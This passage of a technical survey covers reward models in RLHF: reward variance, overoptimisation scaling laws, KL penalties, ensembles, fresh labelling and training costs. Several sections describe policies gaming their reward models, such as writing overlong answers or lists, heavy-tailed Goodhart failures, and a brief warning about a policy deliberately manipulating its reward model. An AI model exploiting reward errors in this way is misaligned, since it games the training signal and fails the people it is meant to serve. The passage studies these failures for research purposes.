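| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
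| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs, since the same judge scores 65 on one benchmark and 88 on another.

Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies, at between 0.22 and 0.38. The proportion of verdicts that were correct and also had sound reasons correlated at between 0.92 and 0.96. But these correlations come from a handful of judges, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons, and with so few points one collapsed policy can account for much of a correlation. One case also goes against the explanation. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone raised its rate of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy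 trained with the original Qwen3-14B. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well raised the policy's average to 61.7. Another problem is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote most of the reference reasons and did the comparing. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

Having a judge reason before its verdict can make it more accurate without improving the policy it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge creative writing, some by reasoning first and others by answering at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. The judges then picked the better of two stories written by a policy, which was trained to be more likely to write stories like the winner. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy. One reasoning judge also trained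 a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had made it 82.3% accurate.

The reasoning judges were trained only with rewards for correct verdicts, so they may have learned reasoning that worked on the training stories but not on the policy's new ones. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. They also measured quality with a larger learned judge, trained on Reddit votes. On a small sample of the stories, a different judge preferred those from the answer-at-once policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting where answering at once had won, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

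### Reward variance

Accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training can fail even when the reward model ranks every possible answer correctly.

What matters besides order is *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a prompt x and a policy π it is

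Var = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄)² ]

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, r(x, y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently. An answer that the policy almost never writes barely affects it.

Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt, and A is the best and D the worst. Two reward models both rank them correctly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1:

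| Answer | Chance that the policy writes it | Score from the first reward model | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| C | 30% | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| D | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Both reward models have 100% accuracy, but nearly all of the second model's reward range lies between D, which the policy never writes, and the rest. The second model's reward variance is 0.00024, about 1,200 times smaller than the first's 0.294.

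The effect on training is easiest to see if each answer has its own adjustable weight, where a higher weight makes the answer more probable. Training then changes an answer's weight in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For A, this product is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, with the first reward model and 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006, with the second, which is 35 times smaller. Researchers call the objective flat in the second case because small changes to the policy hardly alter its value.

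A flat start need not be fatal if the slope steepens quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't. When reward variance is low, the rate at which the slope changes is also small, so the policy can't soon escape. Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, and c depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A 1,200-fold drop in variance raises the minimum time about elevenfold.

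Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would do little to solve the problem. Training estimates the slope from a sample of answers, and when the scores are close together, chance differences between samples can outweigh the real signal. Multiplying the scores amplifies both. Razin and colleagues found in early experiments that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results.

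They also proved that, for policies with a separate weight for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model scores a single good answer far above all the others. It ranks the rest wrongly, but this hardly matters because the policy moves straight to the good answer. At nearly any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

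The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose two different answers to a prompt are both excellent, and each of two reward models gives a high score to just one of them and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but practically never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favours the first, and hardly at all from the other. A policy with the opposite habit will learn quickly only from the reward model that favours the second, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for both policies. For best-of-n, however, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the pattern that Malik and colleagues found.

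The proofs assume infinitely small training steps and exact knowledge of the slope, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels and used them to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. For comparison, they also trained Pythia-2.8B on ArmoRM's own scores, and on a version of those scores that kept their order but shrank the gaps between them. This version was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111, and the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled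 off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design, since the squeezed reward model was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

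Two of the five learned reward models also show how a benchmark can mislead. One was trained only on pairs of the policy's own answers, and the other only on answers from other models. Benchmarks contain other models' answers, and on those the first was 63.0% accurate and the second 76.2%. On the policy's own answers, the first was 66.0% accurate and the second 58.7%, and the first had twice the reward variance of the second.

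Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

### When a wrong score does no harm

Ranking accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which mistakes matter. They used the same rule, in which the push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

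Many of a reward model's scoring errors are harmless. If the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong score for it has almost no effect. A wrong score that is below the policy's average score is usually harmless too, because training then makes that answer rarer, but it does harm if the answer was the best one.

Other mistakes help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. Training pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Even with correct scores, this push is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one. The policy therefore quickly shifts towards the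 mediocre answer, and once it writes little else, it has almost no variance in reward left to learn from. Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay in this state for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

The best-known harmful mistake is to score a bad answer higher than the best one, so that the policy learns to write the bad answer. But a bad answer with only a middling score can also do damage if the policy writes it often, because it can trap the policy in the same way as the mediocre answer described above.

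Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a policy given half the reward for each constraint it met sometimes learned only the easy one, whereas a policy rewarded only for meeting both learned both. In other cases, giving half the reward for each constraint worked better.

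They used this analysis to define *harm-aware accuracy*. Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as correct if the preferred answer scores above all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if all the other answers score below the policy's average, even if the preferred answer scores lower than they do. Calculating it requires sampling some answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training. The result is specific to that policy, as Razin and colleagues' theorem suggests it should be.

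Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. To find out which of several reward models will train a given policy best, a developer still has to train the policy with each one and judge the results by something other than the reward models' own scores.

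## How does the reward model limit the policy trained on it?

Every reward model makes mistakes, and training a policy on its scores favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy generates ten answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That answer probably scored highest partly because it was good and partly because the reward model overrated it.

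As more answers compete, the winner's average quality rises, but so does the average error in its score. Suppose the answers' true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both follow normal distributions. The winner of ten answers then has an average score of 1.72 and an average quality of 1.38, so its score is 0.34 too high on average. With 1,000 answers, the winner's average score is 3.62 and its average quality is 2.90, a difference of 0.72.

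Quality still rises in this example, because four fifths of any gain in score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: the real share is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, here 1/1.25. Random errors of this kind inflate a policy's scores, but they never make further training harmful. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as training goes on.

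The reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes the policy's answers. Suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, so the reward model learned to reward length. The policy then writes increasingly long answers, eventually longer than any the labellers judged. The reward model keeps raising their scores even though the extra length no longer improves them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a general pattern in which superficial features dominate the score on kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data.

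Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out, because an overoptimised policy also gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, even though those scores no longer measure what people want.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward at many points in training, and asking people each time would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

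In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two simple curves fitted the true reward well:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

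The table below works out the reinforcement learning curve for invented values, with a = 1 and two values of b.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward, b = 0.4 | Gain in true reward, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

With b = 0.4, the true reward peaks near d = 4.5, and by d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. With b = 0.3, the true reward peaks at 3.09, near d = 10.3. Lowering b by a quarter thus raises the best attainable gain by more than 70%. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, b fell steadily as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed.

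More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not.

The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on how far it could be trained before its true reward began to fall. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's decision to use a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy, and they warn that their curves may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

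KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing training methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest average reward any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. In its tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short. So the training algorithm also limits the policy, even when the reward model is perfect.

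A gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it does not represent them faithfully. Its judgements are always consistent, unlike people's, and it is a language model of the same family as the proxies. The experiment also cannot detect cases in which labellers' choices differ from what they really want.

However, tests with human labels have found a similar pattern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and checked them with the other. The scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. The gap probably understates the problem, since reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization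 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve even fits DPO, which has no separate reward model.

### The limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues didn't find a formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model of the problem.

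In their model there is a large stock of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these answers suitable, each with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons to choose a suitable answer, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed a budget K. Aouad and colleagues proved that, however cleverly it uses them,

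gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain is the average true reward minus μ. The smaller of the divergence budget and the logarithm of the amount of relevant data determines the maximum gain.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence budget, it uses a general inequality about averages. If one distribution has a KL divergence of K from another, then the average of any quantity f under the first is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2, because the rewards are normally distributed. Dividing by t gives

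gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data, the argument is a matter of counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the policy can expect only μ from those. At best, then, it does as well as someone who knows the exact reward of each of the 2pM answers and picks the highest. The highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for the option of settling for an average answer.)

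A developer can come fairly close to this ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, the developer could compare every pair among 447 answers to get their complete ranking. The policy would then pick the best suitable answer. Aouad and colleagues showed that, for large M and K, the ceiling is at most about 1.4 times the gain from this approach. The approach also works with noisy labels if the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won.

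Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. Suppose p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is σ√(2 log 2,001), or 3.90σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons it is 4.45σ, so ten times the data raises the ceiling by about 14%. Another tenfold increase would add about 11%.

The formula can also help decide how far to train. With 100,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above log 2,001, or 7.6, can't raise the best possible result. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the limit is 9.9. For best-of-n, these limits correspond to choosing among about 5,400 and 54,000 answers. Choosing among more answers makes it more likely that one is chosen because of an error in the reward model, without raising the best possible result.

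Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For testing, the chat model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues used each proxy to choose the best of n answers, for many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward across those values.

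With error-free labels, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √M accounted for 80% and a straight line for 57%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the figure for the √(log M) curve fell to around 95 or 96%. The results were almost the same when they reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate the policy that ideal reinforcement learning would produce.

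This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, so it can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

The proof also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers it doesn't include. Real reward models generalise to answers that nobody has compared, and in the experiment every test answer was new. The curve seems to keep its shape despite this difference, but the proof doesn't explain why. The theorem describes the best that any policy could do, so it doesn't predict how far a badly trained policy will fall. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they found each peak by consulting the gold model, which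 real developers don't have. The developer in their idealised model also chooses all the comparisons in advance, whereas real developers can choose new ones after seeing what the policy writes.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, and a larger penalty weight, β, reduces the effect of reward model errors. The policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 and β is 0.5, the error multiplies that answer's probability relative to the others by e^1, or about 2.7. If β is 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the true reward lost to errors can grow exponentially with the size of the errors and with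 1/β.

The penalty seems to work mainly by making the policy stop earlier. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalties and found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. With a penalty, the true reward followed the same rise and fall as without one, but the policy stopped moving sooner, so stopping the unpenalised run at the same distance would have worked as well. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep the policy from moving past the point where the true reward peaks, but can't make that peak higher. The developer also has to find that point, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

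A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also limit how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies against a single reward model whose training labels were 25% wrong. Eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's gain in true reward.

The KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of reward model error. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of less than 0.1, yet its average proxy reward rises by about 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can happen when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more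 slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does work, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. If the models make different mistakes, exploiting all of them at once is harder for a policy. Suppose four reward models give a bad answer −0.5 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 3. Averaging the scores gives 0.2, which removes most of the error, while taking the minimum gives −0.5 and removes all of it. A developer can also subtract a penalty from the average when the models disagree.

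Coste and colleagues tested all three methods with ensembles of five reward models, again using a larger gold model in place of people. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and data order. In best-of-n, taking the minimum or penalising disagreement eliminated overoptimisation, even when choosing among 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final true reward by about 75% compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated the rest without visibly reducing performance.

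Results with human labels were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, first had to make scores from different reward models comparable. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and if each model has its own zero for each prompt, the lowest of five scores is meaningless. To fix this, they added a term to the loss that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

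They then compared ensembles of five reward models that all started from the same pretrained model with ensembles in which each started from a separately pretrained model. The separately pretrained reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, yet two of them disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers. This variety made their ensembles better. In a best-of-n test on summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the choosing, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did.

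But even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before. All five reward models had learned to favour these features, so averaging their scores made no difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that as an ensemble grows, errors that average out to zero disappear, while a shared bias remains. An ensemble trained on the same comparisons can therefore correct for chance differences between training runs, but not for anything misleading in the comparisons.

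### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

A more direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, then retrain the reward model and the policy, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the policy has learned to write overlong answers because the reward model scores them too highly, labellers can reject those answers in the new comparisons.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted suggests that the benefit could be large. Suppose each round starts again at the beginning of the curve, with the same a and b, and covers an equal share of the total distance d. Using k rounds instead of one then adds b · d · log k to the true reward. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round covering d = 12.2 ends with no gain, but four shorter rounds covering the same total distance would gain about 6.8. Real rounds are unlikely to work this well, because the easiest improvements come first.

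Bai and colleagues tried this with people, updating their models about once a week. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of early models' answers. The second used an even mixture of comparisons of early models' answers, answers selected by a reward model, and answers from policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, since people both labelled the training data and judged the results. But the labels become harder to learn from as the policy improves. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons of the early answers but only 67% of comparisons of the newest ones.

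Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models and simulated labels. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Starting each round from the original supervised model was also safer than continuing with the latest policy, which often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

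Collecting labels during training may also reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. Their best method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used this to choose which answers to compare. The labels came from a separate reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not from people. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, Asghari and colleagues expect a million labels to be as effective as a billion collected in advance.

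Such ratios may overstate the improvement. When performance rises as slowly with more labels as Aouad and colleagues found, matching even a modest improvement by adding labels takes an enormous number of them. On their formula with p = 0.01, going from a million comparisons to a billion would raise the ceiling by only about 30%.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues' results imply that a larger reward model lets the policy train for longer before quality falls. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this at a more practical scale in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* report. They trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on human and synthetic comparisons, then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy in the same way.

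The policies were tested on ArenaHard, which scores answers to difficult user requests, with and without a correction for style. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best corrected score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, much of the apparent improvement disappeared after the correction. Training records showed that this was because the policy had been raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The policy trained with that model also scored about three percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but programming results hardly differed.

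The larger reward model also needed fewer safeguards against collapse. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy was at its best after 350 training steps, and the run then collapsed. Two changes extended this to 950 steps: a loss calculation that discouraged long answers, and squeezing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1 so that a few extreme scores couldn't dominate. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 91.0 on ArenaHard without these changes or any KL penalty, compared with 90.0 with them.

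The larger reward model was still not reliable on all prompts, and a model ten times as large takes much more compute to run. The Nvidia researchers found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming from this stage and trained those skills later with automatic checks of the answers. When they left the mathematics in, the policy's AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

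## What do the reward model and the training against it cost?

Developers using RLHF pay for human comparisons, for the computing to fit the reward model to those comparisons, and for the computing to train the policy against the reward model. Fitting the reward model is usually the cheapest of the three.

### Human labels

The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2. Lambert estimated from outside the company that Meta had paid about $20 million for them, then corrected this to about $8 million in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, because the original calculation had overlooked that each prompt covered four turns of conversation. The $8 million is a rough figure, since dividing by four would give $5 million and Lambert didn't show the rest of the calculation.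 It works out to about $5.70 per comparison, and to 18 to 40% of the cost of the whole Llama 2 project, which Lambert put at $20 million to $45 million.

Most buyers are smaller than Meta. A typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course. At $5.70 each, that would buy about 88,000 comparisons. But buyers throw out much of their first batches because they are still working out what to ask for. If they discard a quarter, each comparison they keep costs $7.60. Vendors have limited supply and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names. Few teams have time to make full use of the data they buy, and contracts often restrict them from publishing it.

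Developers also pay again whenever they collect new comparisons of an improved policy's answers. At the same price per comparison, collecting ten times as many as Meta did would cost about $80 million, but the benefit grows much more slowly than the cost.

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large. It had grown 88-fold in a year, but Zhu and Kang attribute most of that growth to Mercor and don't expect it to continue.

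The ratio of 3.1 is probably too high. It compares the labelling companies' revenue from all their customers with the cost of a handful of final training runs, and it leaves out the cost of earlier experiments and of building data centres. Those customers also pay for much more than comparisons. For example, reasoning models need problems with checkable answers, which experts often have to write.

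Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that each training example would cost $100 if a person produced it. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their price were ten times too high. At the $5.70 estimated for a Llama 2 comparison, MiniMax's examples would cost about $800,000, or 1.6 times as much as the computing. Neither price suits both kinds of data, because choosing the better of two chat answers is much easier than writing a hard maths problem.

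### Fitting the reward model

The training time of a similar network gives a rough idea of how long it takes to fit a reward model. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter network with a scalar head on eight A100 GPUs. One update on 3.87 million tokens took 151 seconds. A reward model of that size needs nearly the same computation per token, because training either network involves processing the text, producing scores and adjusting all the parameters to reduce a loss.

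Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a report from Amazon, give the sizes of three public sets of human comparisons after removing defective examples:

| Dataset | Usable comparisons | Average tokens in the two answers together |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | 152 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 812 |
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 1,679 |

The answers contain about 125 million tokens. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, a single pass over them would take 82 minutes, or 11 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour). At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $22. Buying the 159,000 comparisons at the Llama 2 price would cost about $900,000.

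Computing would cost more in practice, because the prompts add tokens and developers usually train several reward models before choosing one. A 70-billion-parameter reward model would need about 17 times as much computing. Even so, the labels would cost far more than the training.

### Four models in memory

Training the policy is more demanding because the standard algorithm, PPO, needs four language models at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a *critic*. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides each round of training into three stages: the policy writes answers, the other three models process them, and the algorithm updates the policy and the critic.

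The critic, also called the value function, reads a prompt and the policy's answer so far, and predicts the finished answer's reward. In the simplest version of PPO, the adjustment to each token depends on the *advantage*, the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the final reward is 0.9. If the critic predicted 0.6 after the first sentence, the advantage there is 0.3, and training makes the next token more probable. If the prediction rose to 0.95 by the third sentence, the advantage there is −0.05, and training makes the next token slightly less probable. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, but the critic keeps learning during training while the reward model stays frozen.

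That difference matters for memory. Li and colleagues count 16 bytes for every parameter in training: the parameter itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise master copy and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For four models with 7 billion parameters each, the totals are:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | PPO (GB) | Without a critic (GB) |
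|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 | 112 |
| Critic | 16 | 112 | – |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Reference policy | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | | 252 | 140 |

An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four of them just to hold the 252 GB for its models. The reward model accounts for less than 6% of that. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients, which take up more memory when answers are longer or more are processed together.

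Developers can save memory by training fewer parameters. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the original model and train a small set of additional weights. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated that ordinary PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 220 GB per GPU in their set-up, including activations. With LoRA it took 68 GB.

They then let all four models share one frozen network, with one set of additional weights for the policy and another for the critic. Switching off the policy's additional weights recovers the reference policy, and switching off the critic's recovers the reward model. Memory for the models themselves fell from 53 GB to 16 GB. That left room to process four answers at a time instead of one, and the time per answer fell by 65%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to those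 from ordinary LoRA training. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model the result was reversed, perhaps because such a small network could not both write and score well.

### Doing without the critic

Many recent developers drop the critic altogether. The best-known way to do so is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average of their scores takes the place of the critic's prediction. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, a report on models that reason in Cantonese, give the usual formula:

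advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 2, so training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two have no effect. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores. However, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whereas a critic's estimates can show where the answer started to go wrong.

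Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Chang and colleagues calculate that when one answer beats 15 equal ones, its advantage is 3.75 whether it wins by 1.0 or by 0.1. When a reward model gives every answer almost the same score, tiny and possibly mistaken differences therefore push the policy as hard as large ones. In one stage of their training, in which a language model graded the results of web searches, a run without the division did better at every matched test than a run with it.

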